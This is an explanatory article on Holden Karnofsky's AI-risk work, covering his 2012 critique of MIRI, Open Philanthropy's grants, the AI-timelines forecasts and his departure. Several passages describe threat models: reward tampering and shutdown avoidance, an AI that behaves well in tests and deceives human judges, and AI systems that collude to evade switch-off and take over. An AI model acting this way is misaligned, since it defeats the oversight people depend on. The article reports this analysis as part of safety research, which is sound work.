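# Holden Karnofsky's work on AI risk: Open Philanthropy, his departure, and Anthropic

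## How did a critic of AI-risk work come to make it a funding priority?

Holden Karnofsky is an American philanthropy executive who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2012, he published a long argument against donating to a charity focused on the risks of advanced AI. While he led Open Philanthropy, it became probably the world's largest funder of work on those risks. He left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and later joined the AI company Anthropic.

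Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven, cost-effective programmes that could put more money to use. In September 2011 they announced GiveWell Labs, which could consider any cause. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started their foundation, Good Ventures, the same year. Open Philanthropy grew out of the partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, and Tuna and Moskovitz are still its main funders, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide to donors in the field. Under Karnofsky, its annual grantmaking rose from single-digit millions of dollars to many hundreds of millions, as his successor Alexander Berger (2024) recalled in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*.

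Open Philanthropy chooses causes by three criteria: importance (how many people a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (whether useful work is possible). It also practises what Karnofsky called hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will fail as long as a few might succeed enormously. The AI risk discussed here is harm on a global scale from AI much more capable than anything that existed in the 2010s. People might misuse such a system, or it could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

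### The case against the Singularity Institute

The charity was the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its most prominent thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky. Karnofsky first heard the institute's ideas in 2007, and he never thought the subject was silly. In a 2010 post on the GiveWell blog, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he didn't think the institute was a good place to donate.

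Karnofsky (2012) explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on the web forum Less Wrong. He first summarised the institute's position, which was that within 20 to 100 years someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The AGI would act to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and people would be unable to stop it. Because the things humans value are a tiny subset of possible goals, it would destroy humanity unless its builders took great care. The institute therefore wanted to work out a theory of "Friendliness" beforehand, so that the first AGI would have goals people could live with.

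Karnofsky thought following this advice would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched on an AGI that the institute had formally argued was Friendly, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He borrowed an analogy from Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter. Cryptographers have spent decades proving systems secure, and they still discover that a proof was wrong or that it used the wrong definition of "secure." Karnofsky also thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and this plan would provide none.

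In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) asked how Karnofsky had arrived at his 90% figure. He argued that human values are only finitely complicated, and he didn't see how anyone could know in advance that sane and careful people would miss something. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for his view, so Yudkowsky's objection to the figure holds. But the worry about betting everything on an untested theory doesn't depend on that figure.

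Karnofsky proposed a safer design, which he called tool AI, and gave Google Maps as an example. The program considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look again. He described tools and agents as two-step instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool reports A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. He believed programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, and so could leave execution out. He expected AGI to work this way by default, and he thought a tool-AGI might be so useful for studying Friendliness that it would make the earlier theory pointless.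 In his view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by assuming that an AGI must be an agent.

Yudkowsky saw problems with both steps. Even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and a planner for open-ended problems would have to search far more selectively. Its answer would then depend on which plans the search finds easily, as well as on what the user wanted. Reporting the answer is also difficult. The true explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner explained why a certain DNA sequence would yield a cure for cancer, humans might have no way to check the explanation. One could score plans partly on how well people understand them, but then the program would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. A commenter called Viliam_Bur gave an example of a program that leads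 to a death only by displaying text. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program reports that the patient will unavoidably die soon. The patient then decides to end their life early, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software comes as tools by default. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking anybody, because human approval is usually not worth waiting for. He added that many people who had thought about AI, from Marvin Minsky to Isaac Asimov, had not seen tools as the obvious answer, so the institute could hardly be negligent for not discussing them. He thought building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a safe agent. Karnofsky had anticipated another reply, that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He said that anyone that reckless would skip Friendliness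 theory too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

In the comments, the two men tried to be more exact by using AIXI, a mathematical specification of an AGI by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but have no code for carrying it out. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then act on it. Yudkowsky replied that the first step, computing the best policy, was already a problem. AIXI predicts its own sensory inputs by summing over a huge set of programs, and nobody knows which parts of those programs represent which things in the world. It could be asked to maximise some feature of its inputs, but nobody had worked out how to make it maximise a feature of the outside world.

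That is a good reply about AIXI, but it extends to tools in general only if their builders can see how a system represents the world and reaches its conclusions, and Karnofsky later became less confident that they could. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, wrote that he had always recognised that transparency might be hard to achieve and that agents might be easier to build than tools, but had thought both unlikely. The rise of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) and reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards for its behaviour) changed his mind. He had also noticed that AI researchers who criticised people worried about AI risk never used his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that it was important at all. He didn't abandon the tool approach completely, but he now saw a greater risk that it would prove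 infeasible.

His other objection was that the institute's argument depended on too many specific assumptions, including a sudden jump to AGI. Karnofsky thought specialised AI might well change the world first, so thoroughly that any earlier theory would be useless, and he compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking nonsensical or unimportant. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered that its mission was broader than that one scenario. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission gives donors less to measure, so the organisation has to be more impressive.

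Karnofsky was not impressed by the institute because it had few notable endorsements, had avoided tests of its abilities, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. A thief had also taken $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters told him that the stakes justified donating even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected that reasoning and noted that the institute's leading figures did too. Muehlhauser, who later went to work for Open Philanthropy, had read a draft and largely agreed with his criticisms, especially those of the institute's past organisational competence.

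### What changed his mind

Karnofsky explains his reversal mostly by a change in his view of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important must have a community of qualified people somewhere, that the institute's staff were not those people, and that the experts were silent because they had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people in machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reason to dismiss it.

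The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very close to MIRI's, but presented more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", meaning the difficulty of giving AI systems objectives that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that there were no strong counterarguments he hadn't heard. He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the subject, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

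All this is evidence about the critics, and only indirectly about AI. Failing to find a good counterargument removes a reason to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. The lack of one still did much to persuade Karnofsky, because he had accepted the basic logic in 2007 and had mainly been deferring to people who turned out to have no considered view.

His general outlook had shifted too. He had believed, roughly in line with GiveWell's approach, that good ideas come almost entirely from trial, feedback and correction. But in a scan of 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, he found many that had gone largely as planned with little such feedback. He had also warmed to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, whose members had been urging him for years to take AI risk seriously. MIRI had also improved its operations.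 He summarized all this in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published in September 2016, and wrote that his changes of view had contributed to a significant shift in how Open Philanthropy worked.

The decision had come in May 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the probability that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more. He described that view as moderately robust, and was highly confident that a really thorough investigation would give at least 1%. AI could be transformative by speeding up a few important sciences, even if it lacked many human abilities, so the case for prioritizing AI risk no longer depended on the sudden leap to general intelligence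 that he had objected to in 2012.

He had looked at expert surveys but thought most answers were off the cuff. He relied more on long technical discussions with three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that they were junior and not a representative sample. The figure was therefore hard for any outsider to check, which Karnofsky more or less admitted, and it mattered: without it, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but at a lower priority. (Open Philanthropy's later research on timelines was partly an attempt to do better.)

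In the companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause by the usual criteria. Importance was easy to establish, given the stakes. On neglectedness, he saw a large and growing AI field in which few people worked on reducing the risks, and no private funder of similar size other than Elon Musk. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and early work might be wasted. He changed his mind partly because it might also arrive within 20 years, and partly because he learned of technical problems that people could start on at once. One problem he described involves reinforcement learning. A system that plays Atari games learns whatever raises its score. A far more capable system with access to the real world might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and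 avoid shutdown to keep the reward at its maximum. It might behave well in every test and do this only once deployed.

Karnofsky acknowledged that he and his colleagues might be in an echo chamber made up of their advisers and the effective altruism community. He also thought that publicity about the risks could provoke premature regulation, which he then believed would probably be unhelpful, and that preventing accidents might turn out to be easy. To find critics, staff asked 35 AI researchers they didn't already know well to talk, and 25 did. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few high-profile researchers who might have been sceptical declined. Karnofsky went ahead, and the main commitment that first year was senior staff time, because there were few grants ready to make.

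### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's grants database shows about $2.8 billion in grants from 2017 to the mid-2020s, of which about $336 million, or roughly 12%, went to AI safety. AI safety grants came to about $46 million in 2023. The yearly totals fluctuate because the database records a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. The median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and the mean about $1.67 million, so a few large grants account for much of the total.

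One grant went to MIRI, which Karnofsky had earlier criticized. It received $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Larger technical grants followed, including about $11 million over five years in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety received $4 million, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI, received $6.9 million.

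Open Philanthropy made a much larger single grant for policy research in January 2019, when it recommended $55 million over five years to set up a think tank in Washington, as it recorded in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Muehlhauser investigated the grant, and Open Philanthropy later added $8 million. The centre's first head, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency.

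AI funding has since grown far larger than it was at any point in Karnofsky's time. Staff at Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to direct around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI grants in 2026.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended its most contested grant of the period, $10 million a year for three years in general support for OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old. By one estimate the world spent about $9 million on AI safety that year. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained on its grant page that the money was secondary to Karnofsky joining OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

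OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations outside academia and government most clearly working towards transformative AI at the research frontier. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy's staff had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible. By 2017 they knew of no clear disagreement, but they expected that more disagreements might arise.

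The page also disclosed personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views, and Amodei was one of the three friends behind the 20-year forecast. Some of the people best placed to tell Karnofsky that OpenAI mattered therefore worked there, though that doesn't make the judgement wrong.

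Criticism came quickly. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought its real value to OpenAI was validation, because a respected funder of safety work was vouching for a company that also built the technology. As OpenAI grew, critics began to say that the grant had helped speed up a race to build advanced AI. It is hard to believe the money itself had that effect, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had already committed. Hoffman's argument is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy itself hoped the partnership would lend legitimacy to safety research, and it could just as easily lend legitimacy to OpenAI.

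Karnofsky was asked about the grant years later and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. He said the grant was partly a way to get a board seat for a few years, so Open Philanthropy could help with governance at a crucial early stage. The grant page gives no date or reason for his leaving the board.

That defence depends on what he did with the seat. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would judge the partnership partly by whether it changed OpenAI's activities in concrete ways. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who defended the arrangement said that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had offered the seat more as an invitation than as a sale. The same discussion includes a caution that it is very hard to establish what any one director changed.

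## What case did he make that this could be the most important century?

In 2019 Open Philanthropy began building a research team whose forecasts outsiders could check more easily than Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky called the team's work "worldview investigations." The team would identify debatable beliefs that strongly affected Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, study the arguments on each side, and write them up clearly enough for others to challenge. He would consider it a major benefit if the work changed the minds of his staff or their critics.

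The work was harder than Karnofsky had expected. The questions didn't fit within any one field, so an analyst had to learn the literature of several without becoming an expert in any. The team started on a number of questions about AI but soon dropped all except whether there was a strong case that transformative AI might arrive within a couple of decades.

### What the researchers estimated

Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* lists the first reports, which were by Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and David Roodman. Carlsmith asked how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. After more than 20 conversations with experts, he concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough. In 2021 he wrote a second report, on whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity. He split the danger into six conditions,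 such as strong incentives to build AI that plans and acts in the world, and some of those systems seeking power in ways their makers didn't intend. He estimated the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the estimates to get about 5% by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10%.

Davidson estimated the probability of transformative AI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how many researchers and how much computing power had gone into the effort, and the fact that it hadn't yet succeeded. His central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. A long record of failure would have lowered these estimates, but the field dated only from 1956 and investment in it was rising quickly.

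Roodman fitted a curve to thousands of years of economic history. Because growth had sped up over that period, his curve went to infinity within this century, which one can read as growth accelerating until it hits some physical limit. The curve implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Davidson then examined whether economic theory ruled out explosive growth, which he defined as more than 30% a year. He found no good economic reason to dismiss the idea that AI could cause it by 2100.

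### Biological anchors

Cotra's report influenced Karnofsky's forecast most. When she posted it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that it might contain errors and didn't yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

A system in training may attempt a task millions of times, adjusting its internal connections as it goes. Every attempt uses computing power, which costs money. Cotra asked how much it would cost to train a system as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it.

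She began with Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and multiplied it by ten in case engineers turn out to be less efficient than evolution. This gave 10¹⁶ operations a second. GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020, had 175 billion adjustable connections, less than 0.2% of the roughly 100 trillion synapses in a human brain.

The next step was to estimate how long each attempt would take. A person can label a photograph in a second, but needs months to write a scientific paper. The computation needed for training is roughly the operations per second, times the seconds per attempt, times the number of attempts. Other things being equal, learning a task that takes a year therefore requires about 30 million times as much computation as learning one that takes a second. But long tasks may break down into short ones. A system that has learned to write a good next sentence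 can write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly. Nobody knew how far this would work for scientific research, and Karnofsky reported in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

At the high end, such a training run would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. So Cotra projected three trends: cheaper hardware, algorithms that need less computing for the same result, and bigger budgets, which might reach $1 trillion or more. Her forecast date is when the budget covers the cost. She repeated the calculation under several assumptions and took a weighted average. Even when she assumed that training would require as many computations as all animal brains have performed in the history of evolution, she got about a 50% chance by 2100. Karnofsky summarised her overall result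 as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her personal forecast earlier, to about a 35% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2040. Her main reason was that AI might only need to automate most AI research, because the improved systems could soon automate the rest of science. Davidson built a similar feedback loop into a 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. His median estimate for going from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% was about three years.

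### Why the present is unusual

In 2021 Karnofsky set out his conclusions from this research in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that humanity might develop AI this century that leads quickly to a civilisation spread across the galaxy, and that how this happens could shape the next several billion years. He didn't assume that the result would be good. He summarised the argument in *The "most important century" blog post series*, and wrote that he hoped either to draw attention to the idea or to hear why it was wrong.

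Karnofsky had long been suspicious of the idea that this could be the most important century because it sounded like a delusion of grandeur. The opening post, collected in Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, responds to that suspicion. Even if people took another 100,000 years to settle the galaxy, he argues, those alive today would still be living at the very start of a process lasting billions of years, and the delay would be too short to see on a timeline of the galaxy. Anyone who denies that the present is special has to believe that no descendant of humanity, including any machine, will ever spread that far, which Karnofsky also thought was strange. This argument only supports the claim that the era is unusual, so he needed something else to single out the century.

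For that he turned to economic growth. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumed that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be larger by a factor of

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

He then estimated the number of atoms available. A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 × 10¹² times that of the sun, and the sun weighs about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. If all of this were hydrogen, the lightest element, the galaxy would contain about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's.

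Some readers objected that an economy can grow in value without using more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky agreed that this was possible in theory and said he had never meant the calculation as a mathematical proof. But he still thought the numbers were too large. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as the world economy produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person for whom every second was that good. An economy growing 2% a year would exceed even that in about 9,150 years.

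This arithmetic makes it very hard to believe that the growth of the last two centuries is permanent, but it gives almost no indication of when or how that growth will end. The economy could slow gradually over several thousand years, with no explosion and no role for AI. Karnofsky listed stagnation, explosion and collapse as possible endings. He took an explosion seriously because of Roodman's evidence that growth had been accelerating. That evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued that estimates of ancient output are too poor to distinguish a long acceleration from a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the debate was open.

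### From automated science to the most important century

Karnofsky then explains how growth could accelerate again. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. This feedback loop ended about two centuries ago because people stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI could restore it if societies could use their extra resources to build more computers that do the work of researchers.

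Karnofsky called the AI that could do this PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement." *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defined it as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a collection of systems, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors and others managing the work. It wouldn't need to match people at everything, so Karnofsky could avoid arguing about "artificial general intelligence." Computers already helped with research, but people still had to do part of it, and the number of people available limited its pace. PASTA could copy itself and look for cheaper ways to make more copies.

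The AI could also be misaligned. Karnofsky imagined a system that does well in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, because that often goes with making money or advancing technology. It might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its designers might not notice until it had become very capable. They couldn't check by looking inside it, because they would mostly find a vast set of numbers.

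The words "essentially all" matter in the definition because any steps left to people limit how much research can speed up. If AI did 90% of the steps in a research project instantly and people took as long as ever over the remaining 10%, the project would go at most ten times as fast. In a 2017 paper on AI and growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued more generally that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back a whole economy. Karnofsky later listed full automation as a weak point of the series and admitted he should have said more about it.

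Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, then gave his forecast for transformative AI and compared it with the main evidence:

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's minimal-information estimate | 8% | 13% | 20% |

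A minority of the surveyed researchers answered a slightly different version of the question and gave much later dates. Karnofsky also thought the respondents hadn't considered the matter very hard. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* (2022), Vasco Grilo and Simon Holm found his forecast reasonable given the underlying reports, and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of them. But Karnofsky's own organisation had produced most of those reports, so the check mainly shows that he had read them fairly.

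He agreed that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but he didn't think people should wait for a mature field of experts, because transformative AI might come first. He compared the situation to the early days of COVID-19. He also thought publicising the idea was the best way to find its flaws. After several years of looking for a fatal objection, he was more convinced than before.

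Karnofsky ends the series without much of a plan. He wrote that many actions might make things worse, and that he felt "underqualified and ignorant" about what to do next. He compared humanity to passengers in a plane accelerating down a runway who are discussing how to adjust their seatbelts. Instead of a call to action, he issued a "call to vigilance", asking readers to do whatever looks good on almost any view and to get into a position to do more later. His claim was already influencing where money went. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him about the series, described it as part of the worldview behind Open Philanthropy's long-term grantmaking.

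### The dispute over the forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Karnofsky's opponent in the 2012 debate, attacked biological anchors in December 2021, arguing that brains and computers work so differently that the resources one uses are almost no guide to what the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will use 20 watts. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had made a similar comparison of computing power in 1988 and expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. Yudkowsky also thought a new approach to AI might make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find better ones before then, so he expected transformative AI sooner than she did.

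Karnofsky replied later that month. His fullest defence is in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he granted most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force method in the model, and he agreed that computing power probably wasn't the only obstacle. But even absurdly large training runs looked likely to be affordable by 2060, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if they failed, which he would normally translate into a 60–65% probability of success, but he lowered it to 50% because the claim was so extraordinary. He could sympathise with anyone who said between 25% and 75%.

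That is a good answer to people who expected transformative AI much later than Cotra did. It is less useful for setting the earliest plausible date. Karnofsky also had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, but he argued for that limit mostly by saying that too many uncertain things would have to happen first.

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work." Another blogger, Nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's elaborate model essentially reduced to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist added in passing that her forecast of progress in algorithms was also shaky. Cotra had acknowledged this herself, saying she had spent the least time on that component.

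Explosive growth was open to separate doubts, because AI could arrive on schedule without transforming the economy that fast. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023, including those about regulation and production bottlenecks. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but thought that nobody should be highly confident of it. That November, a response from the Foundation for American Innovation, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, treated their paper and Davidson's report as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Rich economies struggle to sustain even 3% growth, and increasing that rate tenfold would take more than clever software. Davidson had shown that explosive growth was consistent with some standard models, not that it would happen.

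### How the forecast fared

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought Cotra had been right about the hard parts. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more computing power, and her estimates of spending and hardware prices had been close. Yudkowsky had thought a new paradigm might replace deep learning, and none had, but he was right that a forecast of the 2050s was too late.

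Her largest mistake was to underestimate how fast algorithms would improve. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't train for that goal directly. Algorithms at the frontier improved by about 200% a year, against the 30% or so in her model. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she and Davidson expected effective computing power (the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. At a steady rate, a trillionfold increase would take about 12 years instead of about 22. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

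In 2021 Karnofsky had already written that Cotra's report seemed more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but he kept his forecast close to hers because he preferred to err on the conservative side. That is sensible for a scientist making a surprising claim, but for a funder deciding how soon to prepare, predicting too late a date is more dangerous than predicting one too early.

By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were doing a growing share of the research inside AI companies. People still did part of that research, so this fell short of PASTA, but AI was much further along than one would have expected from a forecast centred on the 2050s.

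## Why did he stop running Open Philanthropy, and then leave?

Karnofsky gave up running Open Philanthropy in stages. He wanted to work on AI risk directly, and he had never meant to run one organisation indefinitely. First, in mid-2021, Alexander Berger became co-CEO. Berger was already leading most of the work whose results people could hope to verify within their lifetimes, while Karnofsky concentrated on the very long-run future. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that the promotion made this division official. Both men now reported directly to the board.

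Berger oversaw more than half the staff and giving, covering global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity, the worldview investigations and efforts to bring more people into work on the long-run future. Berger's teams judged grants by roughly how much health or wellbeing they added, while Karnofsky's judged them by how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future. Karnofsky acknowledged that some premises behind this work might not become clear for decades.

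### From whether to what

His 2021 series had offered little advice, so in 2022 he began another about what might go wrong and what people could do about it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he considered only whether AI systems could defeat humanity, leaving aside why they might try.

He took his figures from Cotra's biological anchors report. In his scenario, someone trains an AI in about 2036 that can do anything a person can do while working remotely. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so the developer could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and there might soon be billions of them.

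Karnofsky thought vastly superhuman AI of the kind Bostrom described was possible, but his argument works even if no AI ever surpasses the most capable humans. He argued that switching off the servers might not stop AI systems, because they could recruit people to rent servers for them or make a company's machines look as if they were doing their normal work. They might also behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people do before a revolution. He also didn't think a balance of power between companies or countries would help if the AI systems all sided with one another.

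That last condition matters a lot, because if AI systems from different developers didn't cooperate, a billion copies wouldn't be a single army, just as a billion people aren't. Karnofsky assumed cooperation for the sake of argument and left motives to later posts. He still thought the conclusion shifted the burden of proving safety to anyone about to build such systems, because few things could end civilisation if they "tried".

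That left the question of what to do, since an action that helps on one theory of the future can do harm on another. Slowing down looks wise if the main danger is carelessness, but less so if the main danger is that the wrong government develops transformative AI first. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI strategy nearcasting*, proposed planning as if transformative AI were going to arrive soon, in a world much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", which can mean estimating who would win an election held today, and is easier than predicting the real result. Plans made in advance would be especially valuable if AI did come that soon, because people would have little time to think. He also hoped that repeating the exercise over the years would provide some feedback, though he expected any nearcast to look silly in places in hindsight.

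Karnofsky (2022) gave a detailed example in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, published on 29 August. It follows a fictional company called Magma that could build transformative AI within a year. Magma trains its systems by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of. A system trained this way might learn to fool the judges, much as the system in his 2016 example tampers with its reward, and punishing the misbehaviour they notice might only teach it to wait. Karnofsky called the danger of deploying such a system "action risk". If Magma holds back, it faces "inaction risk", because someone less careful may go ahead.

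Karnofsky proposed that Magma build AI systems that were powerful but safe enough to use, then have them work on the problem. They could do alignment research, patch security holes and help governments detect dangerous projects. To train them, Magma might have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, or break a task into pieces small enough for people to check. It might also look for dishonesty in a system's internal calculations, though researchers could do little of that in 2022. Karnofsky judged the risk of misaligned AI to be "serious but not inevitable."

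He had assumed that Magma would have six months to two years before a rival could deploy anything similar. If a rival were only weeks behind, the company would have no time for most of this, and safety would depend on whether several developers could agree to wait. This is a good reason to want common standards, which he turned to next.

### The leave of absence

On 23 February 2023 Karnofsky announced that he would take leave from 8 March for about three months, possibly longer, with Berger as sole CEO in the meantime. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that transformative AI might arrive within the decade. He didn't think this was more than 50% likely, but the chance was too high for his comfort, and he suspected he could help more by working on safety directly than by making grants. He would start with safety standards, meaning documented expectations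 that AI companies won't build or deploy systems that a proper evaluation shows to be too dangerous. Companies would hold themselves to these standards at first, and governments might enforce them later.

His other, much older reason was that at both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy he had aimed from the first day to build an organisation that could be great without him, and then to go and build something else. He had been discussing how to get there with Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz since 2018, and they had spent more than a year preparing for this step, so it wasn't a sudden reaction to the latest AI models. In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), an interview he gave during his leave, he said it was "not my happy place to be at the top of that org chart." He was then advising a group that designed tests for dangerous AI capabilities, and studying how standards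 work in more mature industries. He thought this work suited him because it was at an early stage and he was used to starting things in vaguely defined areas.

One reader of the announcement was surprised and confused, having expected Karnofsky to do much more for AI safety as head of a large funder than by working on it himself. Moskovitz agreed that Karnofsky had a lot of leverage in that job, but said people with his knowledge of the subject were in "shockingly short supply" and urgently needed. Another commenter pointed out that getting companies to agree on standards is still a kind of leadership, and quite different from writing code. Cotra, speaking for herself, thought it could make sense for him even to study machine learning and do research, as a foundation for building a team later.

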